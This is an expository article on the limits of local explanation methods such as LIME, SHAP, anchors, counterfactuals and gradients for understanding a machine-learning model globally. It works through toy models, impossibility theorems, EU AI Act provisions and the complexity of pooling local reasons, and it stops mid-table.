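# Why local explanations fail to give a global understanding of a machine-learning model

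## Local explanations, global explanations and the gap between them

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as the details on a loan application, and returns an output, such as the probability that the borrower will default. Many accurate models, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine so many numbers that nobody can work out how they behave by reading the numbers. Researchers call such models black boxes, and explainable AI is the field that builds tools for understanding them.

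Most popular explanation tools deal with one output at a time. A local explanation is a statement of why a model gave its output on one input, for example that it refused an applicant mainly because of her income. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all inputs, or over a stated population of them, for example that it refuses everyone who earns under £20,000 and owns no property. Local explanations are easier to produce, because a model too complicated to summarise may still behave simply around a single case. However, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) point out in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* that it remains unclear how far the inspected case represents the model's general behaviour. This is a difficulty for the many people who hope that enough local explanations, read side by side or averaged, will show how the whole model works.

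Local and global explanations differ in scope, the set of inputs over which an explanation should hold. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a simple model T that imitates the black box f on some region A of the input space. T's fidelity is how closely it reproduces f's outputs. The error L(T, f, A) measures how badly T reproduces f on A, and the complexity Ω(T) can be, for example, the number of rules in T. T explains f on A if its error is close to the lowest that any candidate can reach and its complexity stays under a set limit. The explanation is global if A covers all the inputs that matter for the task, and local if A is a ball of radius r around one input.

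This definition does not constrain how T relates to f outside the ball. Some explanations have a scope between local and global. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains groups of inputs, called cohorts, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) looks for a partition of the input space into cells where the model behaves in one way throughout.

### Five ways to explain one prediction

The simplest local explanation of a numerical model is its gradient at the input. For each feature (one component of the input, such as age or income), the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

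LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), does something similar without access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output on each copy. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and reports the few largest coefficients. The result is a feature attribution, a local explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output.

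SHAP produces feature attributions by a different route. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Write v(S) for the model's average output when one holds the features in the set S at their actual values and lets the others vary. Now reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change in v that it brings. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. With d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

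φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The SHAP values for an output add up to the difference between that output and the model's average output, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A SHAP value is local only in that it concerns one output, since its calculation uses a whole background population. Meng and colleagues note that two models that behave identically on a group of inputs can therefore receive different attributions for those inputs.

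Anchors are if-then rules that hold near an input. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example for a model that rates film reviews. If the words "not" and "bad" both appear, the model predicts a positive review. A rule qualifies if its precision, the probability that the model gives the same prediction when the rule applies, reaches a threshold such as 0.95. Among qualifying rules, the method searches for the one with the highest coverage, the share of inputs to which it applies.

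A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses the example of a lender that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with an income of £45,000.

### Two models with the same explanation

Models with two features are enough to show the gap. Suppose x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. Model f is their product, f = x1·x2, which is 1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ. Model g is their average, g = x1/2 + x2/2. Model f is all interaction, meaning that its output depends on the features jointly and cannot be split into separate effects. Model g has no interaction, because each feature contributes half its value regardless of the other.

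Both models return 1 for the input (1,1). With no feature revealed, v is the average output over the four possible inputs, which is 0 for both models. When x1 = 1 is revealed and x2 varies, f returns 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average is still 0. Model g returns 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so its average rises to 1/2. Revealing only x2 has the same effect, by symmetry. With both features revealed, v is 1 for each model.

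For f, then, the order x1, x2 gives x1 a credit of 0 and x2 a credit of 1. The reverse order gives x2 nothing and x1 the whole 1. The average over the two orders is (1/2, 1/2). For g each feature earns 1/2 in either order, and the attributions are again (1/2, 1/2). (For a linear model there is a shortcut, which Lundberg and Lee state for independent features: the SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from its mean, here x1/2 and x2/2.)

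Repeating the calculation for the other inputs gives this table.

| Input (x1, x2) | Output of f | SHAP values for f | Output of g | SHAP values for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−1/2, −1/2) | 0 | (1/2, −1/2) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1/2, −1/2) | 0 | (−1/2, 1/2) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | −1 | (−1/2, −1/2) |

The models agree on one input in four. At (−1,−1) they return opposite outputs with opposite attributions. Yet the usual way to summarise SHAP values over a dataset is to average their absolute values, which gives 1/2 for x1 and 1/2 for x2 in both models.

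### Where the step from local to global can fail

At (1,1), the explanation fits more than one model. SHAP divides each interaction evenly among the features involved (*InstaSHAP*, 2025), so a half share of a joint effect looks the same as a separate effect of one half. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) concludes more generally that one input's Shapley values cannot show whether a model consists of separate effects or complicated interactions. A feature can even receive zero while taking part in several interactions whose signs cancel. The problem is particularly bad for products. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an example in which each of d features receives f(x)/d whatever its own value, and the f in the table is such a product with d = 2.

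Other kinds of local explanation are somewhat better or no better at telling f and g apart. Both models have the same single anchor at (1,1), "if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the output is 1". A counterfactual does distinguish them, because changing x1 to −1 takes f to −1 but g only to 0. However, a model that just returns x1 has the same counterfactual as f. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) concedes that one number per feature merges individual and joint effects, and proposes SHAP interaction values, which report them separately. At (1,1) these would assign all of f's output to the interaction and none of g's. The ambiguity therefore depends on the method, although *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that it extends well beyond this toy case.

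Another problem is that even when a local explanation is accurate for its own input, a reader usually does not know which other inputs it applies to. Suppose an analyst has learned that x1 = 1 contributed +1/2 at (1,1) and then sees the input (1,−1), where x1 has not changed. The contribution is still +1/2 in g but becomes −1/2 in f, and the analyst cannot tell from the attribution at (1,1) which will happen. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem in their review-rating model. LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", which a reader might wrongly apply to a sentence containing "not good". *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) makes the point with a loan model, where income alone may adequately explain one applicant's result but explain little across applicants if the model's outcomes depend on how features interact.

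There is also no single correct neighbourhood. Wachter and colleagues drew a wavy curve of a single variable and fitted straight lines to it at one point, over windows of different widths. Some lines sloped up and others down, so the explanation of the same score at the same point reversed with the width of the window. They compare this to asking a passer-by for the way north. Pointing is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back. Anchors avoid this problem because each rule includes the conditions under which it applies, but those conditions are often narrow. In the toy example, the anchor covers only a quarter of the inputs.

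Aggregation, meaning any procedure that turns many local explanations into one description of the model, can discard information that the explanations contain. The full table above determines both models completely, since the two attributions in each row add up to the output. Taking the mean absolute value keeps only the average size of the attributions and loses their signs, along with any link between the sign and the other feature. For this reason, Lundberg and colleagues recommend plotting every attribution against the feature's value. At x1 = 1, such a plot would show one height for g and two for f, +1/2 and −1/2. They read this kind of vertical spread as a sign of interaction. The plot shows that x1 interacts with another feature, but a reader with forty features still has to find out which one. Van der Linden and colleagues note that every choice of aggregation brings in assumptions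 about how local explanations represent the model. Summing attributions over texts, for example, assumes that words which occur more often matter more, and so favours words like "the" and "and". Experiments are needed to establish how badly average SHAP rankings mislead on real data.

Finally, readers can draw the wrong conclusion from explanations that would support the right one. Someone who looks at the four rows for f may report that the two features are equally important, which is true but omits the main fact about f, that the signs have to match. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that people misjudge which new cases resemble the explained one, and so apply a local explanation where it does not hold. Psychologists have also described an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate how well they understand a complex system until their understanding is tested, so a reader's confidence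 is weak evidence of understanding. Whether a set of explanations contains the global information is a separate question from whether people extract it.

### What would count as global understanding

The word "understanding" is so vague that almost any explanation would count as providing it, so it helps to define what a person who understands a model should be able to do.

One such ability is predicting the model's output on new inputs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) calls this kind of test forward simulation. A person receives an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A test of global understanding must use inputs whose explanations the person has not seen. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this ability central to interpretability, and they care especially about cases where people feel sure.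 Someone who confidently predicts what a model will do but is often wrong does not understand it.

Another test is to predict how changing an input will affect the output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) shows people an altered input and asks them what the model will now do. Attributions can mislead on this test even when they are correct by their own definition. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the example model X1 + 2·X2·X3, with independent features that average zero. At (1,1,1) all three features receive the same Shapley value, but a small change to X2 or X3 moves the output twice as far as the same change to X1.

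Either test needs a baseline, because people can often guess a model's output from common sense. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which applies the method to language models that answer questions, has the predictor guess the model's answer to a new question twice. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the new question, and then sees the explanation as well. The explanation gets credit only for the improvement between the two attempts.

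A more demanding test is to state the rule, which for f is "1 if the signs match, −1 if they differ". Someone can predict most of the outputs without knowing this rule. Suppose they know that f returns 1 at (1,1) and that changing either feature alone gives −1. They may conclude that f returns 1 only when both features are 1. This incorrect rule predicts three of the four outputs correctly but fails at (−1,−1). It also implies that changing one feature there makes no difference, when the output actually falls from 1 to −1.

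The last test is the practical one of finding the model's errors, especially those that accuracy figures hide. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that relies on such an accidental correlation scores well on held-out data from the same source but may fail on new patients. A local explanation that lists the ID number would expose the fault at once. Of the four tests, this one is the most favourable to local explanations, because a single case can be enough to reveal a fault. It takes far more evidence to show that a model has no such fault, or to determine how many of its predictions depend on one.

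### Whether anyone meant them to be global

One can object that local explanations were never meant to give a global understanding. They explain a single decision, and for some purposes that is what is needed. Wachter and colleagues propose counterfactuals explicitly for individual decisions, to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change next time. They argue that none of these aims requires an account of the system's internal logic. They also acknowledge that counterfactuals may not suffice where it matters how the system functions, and do not provide the statistical evidence needed to check it for bias. Regulators can have equally narrow needs. *SHARC* (2026), a study of models that estimate a bank's losses under market stress, deliberately uses local SHAP values, on the ground that auditors want an explanation of each capital figure and not a summary of average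 behaviour.

The objection holds for the refused applicant, who needs to know about her own case and perhaps one near it. But it does not fit how toolmakers have presented their methods. The LIME paper already proposes explaining several representative predictions "as a way to provide a global understanding", and includes an algorithm for choosing them. Lundberg and colleagues subtitled their paper "From Local Explanations to Global Understanding". The claim persists in a 2026 survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, which states that most local approaches can be averaged globally to give insight into a model's general behaviour.

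Users also move from local explanations to a global view of the model, whether or not anyone encourages them to. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) reports research in which people may form a mental model of an algorithm, an idea of how it behaves, from a collection of individual explanations. This is unsurprising, because anyone who has read twenty explanations from one model will have expectations about the next.

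*SHARC* defends the local view, but even it suggests averaging SHAP values over the full test period as a natural next step that could inform model monitoring. For f and g, every feature has an average SHAP value of zero and an average absolute SHAP value of one half. A bank that monitored only these averages could therefore replace one model with the other and see no change.

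## Proofs about what a single local explanation reveals

The product x1·x2 and the average of x1 and x2 have the same SHAP values at (1,1), so one local explanation can fit two very different models. This example alone proves little, because the explanation might still rule out thousands of other models. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove how much a local explanation rules out. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation at one input narrows down the model's behaviour at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether attributions can show how the output responds when one feature changes, which users often want to know.

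### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues, in the September 2025 version of their paper, start with the set F of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. F might contain all decision trees with at most three levels of questions, or all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The user picks an input x0 and learns the model's output there. This rules out every function in F with a different output at x0 and leaves a smaller set, F_predict. The user then receives the explanation, which rules out every function in F_predict that it would not fit and leaves the set F_explain.

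An explanation can make F_explain smaller than F_predict and still give the user almost no new information, so this condition is too weak a test of whether an explanation is worth having. For example, a decision tree divides the input space into boxes and returns a constant value in each, so its gradient is zero everywhere except on the borders between boxes. Learning that the gradient at x0 is zero rules out only the trees with a border exactly through x0.

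Günther and colleagues therefore require F_explain to be less complex than F_predict, and they measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Draw n random inputs and toss a coin at each to give it a label σ of +1 or −1. Then pick the function in the set that matches these labels best, scoring it by the average of label times output. The Rademacher complexity of the set is the expected score:

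R_n(F) = E[ max over h in F of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ·h(xᵢ) ].

A set with only one function scores 0, because the coin flips are independent of that function. A set that can produce any pattern of outputs between −1 and 1 scores 1. An explanation is informative if R_n(F_explain) is strictly less than R_n(F_predict).

Suppose the user knows that the model is a straight line on the interval from 0 to 1, with a slope between −1 and 1, and has learned its output at x0 = 1/2. F_predict is the set of such lines that give this output at x0. For n = 1, the line that best fits the label has a slope of 1 or −1, and its expected score is the average distance between a random input and 1/2, which is 1/4. The gradient then fixes the slope, which leaves one line and reduces the complexity from 1/4 to 0, so no explanation could be more informative here.

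Now let F be all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Whatever the random input and its label, some function in F has the known value and gradient at x0 and still changes fast enough to equal the label at the random input. The complexity is therefore 1 both before and after the explanation. Günther and colleagues prove that the two complexities are equal for every n and every model in this class. Their proof takes the function that fits the noise best and alters it in a neighbourhood of x0 too small to contain any of the n inputs.

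An "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output is also uninformative under this definition because it rules out nothing, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model. The definition does not specify what the information is about or how a person would extract it, and Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

The following table lists their main results. A tree's depth is its number of levels of questions.

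| Explanation at one input | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or a polynomial of any degree | a function whose gradient has limited size and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP values | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
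| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any differentiable function | a tree of limited depth, or a function of limited steepness |

### How far a gradient reaches

The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = sin(100x)/100 both return 0 at x = 0. Both also have gradient 1 there, since g′(x) = cos(100x). A user who receives only the output and gradient at x = 0 therefore cannot tell which function the model is. At x = 1, f returns 1 and g returns about −0.005. They diverge well before that, because g peaks near x = 0.016 and falls back to 0 by x = 0.032, while f keeps rising.

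One might hope to exclude the ripple by assuming that the model is not too steep. But cos(100x) stays between −1 and 1, so the ripple is never steeper than the line. Günther and colleagues report that limiting the size of the gradient was their first idea too, and that it is not enough. The ripple differs from the line in how fast its gradient changes. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, which is a bound on curvature. At distance t from x0, it is then within L·t of its value at x0. Adding up these discrepancies from 0 to a distance d gives at most L·d²/2, so

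|f(x) − f(x0) − f′(x0)·(x − x0)| ≤ (L/2)·(x − x0)².

The left-hand side is the error from extending the gradient at x0 in a straight line. For the line, L is 0, so the gradient describes the function everywhere. For the ripple, L is 100. The bound then allows an error of 0.005 at distance 0.01, where the actual error is about 0.0016. At distance 1 it allows an error of 50, which is useless for a function that never exceeds 0.01. The formula also gives the distance from x0 within which the error is sure to stay below 0.01, which is about 0.014 if L is 100 and about 0.45 if L is 0.1.

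Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative when both the gradient and its rate of change are bounded. The bounds can be arbitrarily large, because an explanation counts as "informative" if it reduces complexity by any amount. With L = 100, the gradient is still informative, even though it determines the model's behaviour only in a very small region around x0. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that practical use would require measuring how much information an explanation carries, which their framework does not yet do.

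Some models stay within a small margin of a straight line but can fluctuate inside that margin. A user who knew the line would know nearly everything about such a model. But the gradient at a single point reflects only the fluctuation, and Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative. A model can therefore have a simple global explanation that its gradients do not reveal.

The other remedy is to require more of the explanation, for example a certificate that the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance within a radius r of x0. Such a certificate makes the gradient informative for all differentiable functions of limited steepness, which it is not on its own. For the ripple, a correct certificate over a radius of 0.02 would have to state a δ of 100, so the user would know not to extrapolate. But establishing the certificate requires knowledge of the model throughout the neighbourhood.

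How far from the input an explanation holds is also a question for methods that never compute a gradient. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a common way of computing SHAP values, all approximate the model locally. They differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

### SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals

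Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are also uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, provided that the features vary continuously. This holds even though the calculation of SHAP values uses a background population that can extend over the whole input space, and editing a model in a tiny neighbourhood of x0 barely changes them.

This is because SHAP values are calculated from the averages v(S), which hold the features in S at their actual values. Unless S is empty, v(S) depends only on inputs that match x0 exactly in at least one feature. If an applicant earns £31,417.22, her SHAP values depend on the model's outputs for hypothetical people with exactly her income or exactly her debts, and on its overall average output. A sufficiently irregular model can give any output for someone who earns a penny more. A deep tree can therefore produce the required SHAP values at x0 and still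 fit any labels on a random sample of other people.

This remains true even for sums of one-feature functions, the models for which SHAP works best. In these models, a feature's SHAP value is the value of that feature's function at x0 minus that function's average. But if the function is a deep tree, its value at x0 places no limit on its value right next to x0.

SHAP values are informative for trees of limited depth once n is large enough. Because of local accuracy, anyone who knows the output and the sum of the SHAP values can work out the model's average output, and a shallow tree with a given average cannot fit every pattern of labels. But this argument depends only on the sum, so it does not show that users learn anything from how SHAP divides the sum among features, which is the part they look at.

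Correlated features add another difficulty, because the most widely used version of SHAP varies features independently and so evaluates the model on combinations that may never occur. If two features are always equal in real data, the SHAP values still depend on the model's outputs for inputs where they differ, even though those outputs affect no actual prediction. Günther and colleagues construct a class of functions on a known grid for which this makes SHAP values uninformative, although SHAP values on a known grid are informative when every combination of values can occur.

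An anchor is a rule that covers a whole region. If the rule has no exceptions, every function in F_explain must give the same label throughout that region, so the complexity of F_explain falls, even for trees of any depth. A rule with exceptions is uninformative for such trees, because the exceptions could lie exactly where the sampled inputs fall.

However, this result exposes a weakness in the definition. Suppose an anchor has precision 0.95 and a user draws a new input at random from its region. She can predict the model's label correctly 95% of the time, so by the test of forward simulation she has learned something useful. Under the definition, the anchor still counts as uninformative, because in Rademacher complexity the function is chosen after the inputs are drawn, and some tree always has its exceptions in the worst places. Günther and colleagues write that explanations of this kind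 provide no tangible information "whatsoever" about complex models, which is too strong for anchors. The same objection does not apply to gradients, because without further assumptions a gradient does not support even a probable prediction about any other input.

How much a counterfactual reveals depends on whether it is the smallest change that alters the decision. If it is, every input closer to x0 has the same label as x0, so the user learns the label of a whole ball around x0. This is informative even for deep trees and arbitrary differentiable functions. Practical software usually runs a local search and returns a nearby input with a different label, without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. The user then learns the label of only one more point, and a flexible model can fit that point whatever labels it gives other inputs.

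A shallow tree has less freedom because the extra point uses up one of its few boxes. A limit on the slope also restricts the model near the counterfactual, if the explanation reports the output there and not just the label. For example, if that output is −0.2 and the slope never exceeds 2, the output must stay negative within 0.1 of the counterfactual.

### What an attribution reveals about one feature

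Günther and colleagues count information of any kind, but users tend to want specific information. A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help her. A hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both are questions about how the output changes when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value and the others stay fixed.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that two of the most popular attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot be relied on to answer such questions. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, as both of these are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline, which can be a population or a single reference input. This generalizes the local accuracy of SHAP values. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum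 of one-feature functions, each feature receives the attribution that its own function would receive alone. Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradient with respect to each feature along a straight line from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change between the two inputs.

If a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the output minus the average output. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and consider four models that all return 0 at x = 0.

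| Model | Average output | Attribution at x = 0 | Slope at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 3x² | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −x − 3x² | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −3x² | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| x + 3x² | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Three of the models have an attribution of +1, although a small increase in x raises the output of x − 3x², lowers the output of −x − 3x² and hardly changes the output of −3x². The models x − 3x² and x + 3x² have the same slope but opposite attributions. These mismatches occur because the attribution compares the output with an average over inputs that may be far away, while the slope depends only on nearby inputs.

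Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any way the output might respond to a feature within δ of the input and any number φ, some model responds that way and gives the feature an attribution of φ. The construction keeps the chosen response near the input and bends the function further out until its average over the baseline gives the attribution φ. If there are other features, the model can depend on this one alone, and the attribution method's linearity ensures that the others make no difference. The construction requires part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood and a class of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, such as neural networks of moderate size.

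To show what follows for users, Bilodeau and colleagues set up a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that increasing the feature raises the output, and the alternative that it lowers it. A test is any procedure that takes the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Its specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among models for which the alternative is true. Now take two models with the same attribution, one rising and one falling. The test must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability h for both. Its specificity is then at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h, so

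specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss already reaches a total of 1. The same limit applies to determining whether the output depends on the feature at all.

SHAP values were never meant to be slopes, but people do use them to judge what changing a feature would do. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials by Liu and colleagues (2021), which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem implies that this inference is unsafe without further knowledge of the model.

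A plain gradient is enough to answer the question for sufficiently small changes, but how small they must be depends on the model, as the ripple shows. The gradient describes the model near x0 and gives no guarantee about its behaviour elsewhere. A SHAP value, by contrast, mixes the model's behaviour near x0 with its behaviour elsewhere, and the user cannot separate the two.

Often the better course is to query the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, one can try n random values of that feature within the range of interest and see whether the output ever moves. If the model does not depend on the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. If the output moves by at least ε somewhere in the range, and its slope is at most L, it cannot jump up and straight back down, so a random query has a fair chance of landing where the change is visible. Bilodeau and colleagues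 give the sensitivity as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that one has to vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, with the same limits, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would give a sensitivity above 90%.

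Direct queries need the limit on slope, but the comparison is fair because the impossibility result for SHAP and Integrated Gradients still holds when the models obey the same limit. SHAP also fails despite querying the model many times. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 samples of feature subsets and 100 background samples for each SHAP explanation. SHAP averages the results into one number per feature, which loses most of what the queries could have revealed about a particular question.

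### Whether trained models are more regular

These proofs deal with worst-case models that nobody sets out to deploy, such as the ripple or a tree that makes an exception for people who earn a penny more. Training on real data may well produce smoother functions, and local explanations could work for those even though no theorem guarantees it.

This objection to Günther and colleagues mostly restates their result. If the model is regular, F need contain only regular functions, and the explanation becomes informative. But the user has to learn that the model is regular from some other source, and what people usually know about a model doesn't establish it. For instance, good performance on the training data doesn't show that a model is regular, because one can alter a function near x0 without changing its output on any other training input. Günther and colleagues also cite findings that the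 gradients of ordinary image classifiers are often noisy and hard to interpret, while those of classifiers trained to withstand small disturbances often make sense to people. They also cite work that produced accurate image classifiers with low curvature. So a regular model can perform well, but a developer has to build in the regularity or check for it.

Bilodeau and colleagues address the objection by averaging over models. They consider models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. With n = 2 and a baseline where x averages 0 and x² averages 3/4, the slope at 1 is 2a − 1 and the attribution is a/4 − 1, so their signs disagree whenever a lies between 1/2 and 4. This happens for about 31% of the models drawn, even though the family is far too simple for the impossibility theorem to apply.

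They also tested networks trained in the ordinary way on five standard tabular datasets, covering subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three sets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained the outputs for 20 test inputs. To measure how the output actually changed, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range. They then checked how well the attributions predicted whether increasing or decreasing the feature would raise the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

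SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for a gradient to remain accurate across the neighbourhood around the input.

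The objection is therefore partly right. Ordinary training made some networks regular enough for gradients and LIME to be useful, but it did little for SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Users cannot tell in advance whether a local method will work, since these methods also failed on several tasks. The experiments were limited to small networks, and the image tests treated each pixel as a feature, whereas people interpret images by larger parts. They also tested only predictions about the model's behavior near one input, which should be easier than predictions about the whole model.

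### The right to an explanation in EU law

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of significant decisions made with certain high-risk AI systems. The organisation using the system must provide them. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanation methods could be appropriate under the Act, unless the provider adds something like a certificate of stability. However, an explanation could arguably be clear and meaningful for one applicant without revealing how the model treats anybody else, so the proofs alone do not settle whether local explanations satisfy the Act.

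The article's practical effect is also uncertain for now. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it applies from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 86 unchanged. But it postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, and it is unclear which decisions the right covers before then.

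## Proofs about combining many local explanations

One explanation of one output usually fits many different models, but a user can combine several explanations. If a user had an explanation for every possible input, each paired with the output it explains, the collection would determine the model completely because it would contain every output. However, such a collection wouldn't help anyone who had to read it. The important questions are how many explanations it takes to describe the model's behaviour and how much information a short summary of them retains.

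### How many explanations cover the inputs

If a model has ten features, each between 0 and 1, and a local explanation holds as long as no feature moves by more than 0.1 from the explained input, then each explanation covers a box 0.2 wide in every direction. Covering the range of one feature takes five boxes, two features take 25, and all ten take 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. No arrangement needs fewer, because each box fills only 0.2¹⁰ of the input space. Reading one explanation per second without a break would take 113 days.

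Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, derives the same kind of growth for global explanations. He measures an explanation's size by the length of the shortest program that computes it. For functions of limited steepness, the length needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features, while an explanation of one region can stay short. This can only be true of the worst functions in the class, because a linear function also has limited steepness and one weight per feature describes it completely.

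Real data may need far fewer explanations than the cube does, because they rarely fill it. If all ten features follow from three underlying quantities, the count may be closer to 5³ = 125. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for a related task. Each input has a neighbourhood, and a learner must estimate the share of positive labels in it from a random sample of labelled inputs. The sample size needed depends on how many inputs one can pick so that none lies in another's neighbourhood. Even among these, an input adds to the difficulty only if its neighbourhood contains both labels, or if its label could be anything given the labels of the others. If the data form twenty tight clusters, and all the inputs in a cluster lie in each other's neighbourhoods, one can pick at most twenty such inputs, however many features there are.

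Fewer explanations are enough only for inputs that resemble the data. A user who wants to know how the model treats unusual applicants, or what it will do after the population changes, also needs explanations for inputs outside the clusters.

### Pooling exact reasons

The count of boxes is based on the assumption that explanations stay separate. Some kinds of explanation can be combined exactly, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves what combining them produces. The models it covers take n yes-or-no features and return 0 or 1.

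A local sufficient reason for an input is a set of features that, once fixed at their actual values, determines the output whatever the other features are. It is an anchor without exceptions. A global sufficient reason is a set that is sufficient for every input, so the values of its features always determine the output. A contrastive reason for an input is a set of features that one can change to flip the output, as in a counterfactual. A feature is necessary for an input if it belongs to every sufficient reason for that input. Bassan and colleagues show that this happens exactly when changing the feature alone flips the output.

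Under these definitions, the global reasons can in principle be worked out from all the local ones. A global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every input. Otherwise, one could flip the output without changing any of the features that supposedly determine it. A set that overlaps with every set in a collection is called a hitting set. The smallest hitting set of all the local contrastive reasons is the smallest global sufficient reason. Likewise, the smallest hitting set of all the local sufficient reasons is the smallest global contrastive reason, a set of features that can flip the output from any starting point.

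A single output can have an extremely large number of local sufficient reasons. For example, suppose a model returns 1 if at least half of its features are 1. For an input where every feature is 1, fixing any half of the features guarantees the output, and fixing fewer does not. With 10 features there are 252 equally short reasons, and with 20 there are 184,756. For n features, the number grows like 2ⁿ/√n. Two tools could therefore give correct explanations of the same output that share no features.

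Yet every model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, the set of features that are necessary for at least one input. Each of these features must be in the set because changing it alone flips the output at some input. If two inputs agree on all of these features, changing the other features one at a time turns one input into the other. None of these changes can flip the output, because a feature that flipped it would be necessary at that point and so already in the set. The two inputs therefore have the same output, and no further features are needed.

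The same reasoning shows that every feature in a minimal local reason is necessary for some input, though perhaps not for the input that the reason explains. Pooling the features from one minimal reason for every input therefore gives exactly the global set, but 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion inputs. One well-chosen input can prove that a feature belongs in the set, while proving that a feature does not belong requires ruling out every input.

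The argument also uses intermediate inputs, so every combination of feature values must count as possible. If two features are always equal in real data and a model uses one of them, either can be used to predict the output on those data, so the minimal set is no longer unique.

### When the global question is easier

Bassan and colleagues also compare how hard it is to compute local and global explanations. In the table, "fast" means the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. No known method solves NP-complete or coNP-complete problems without taking exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The classes Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ are thought to be harder still.

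| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient reason for one input | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
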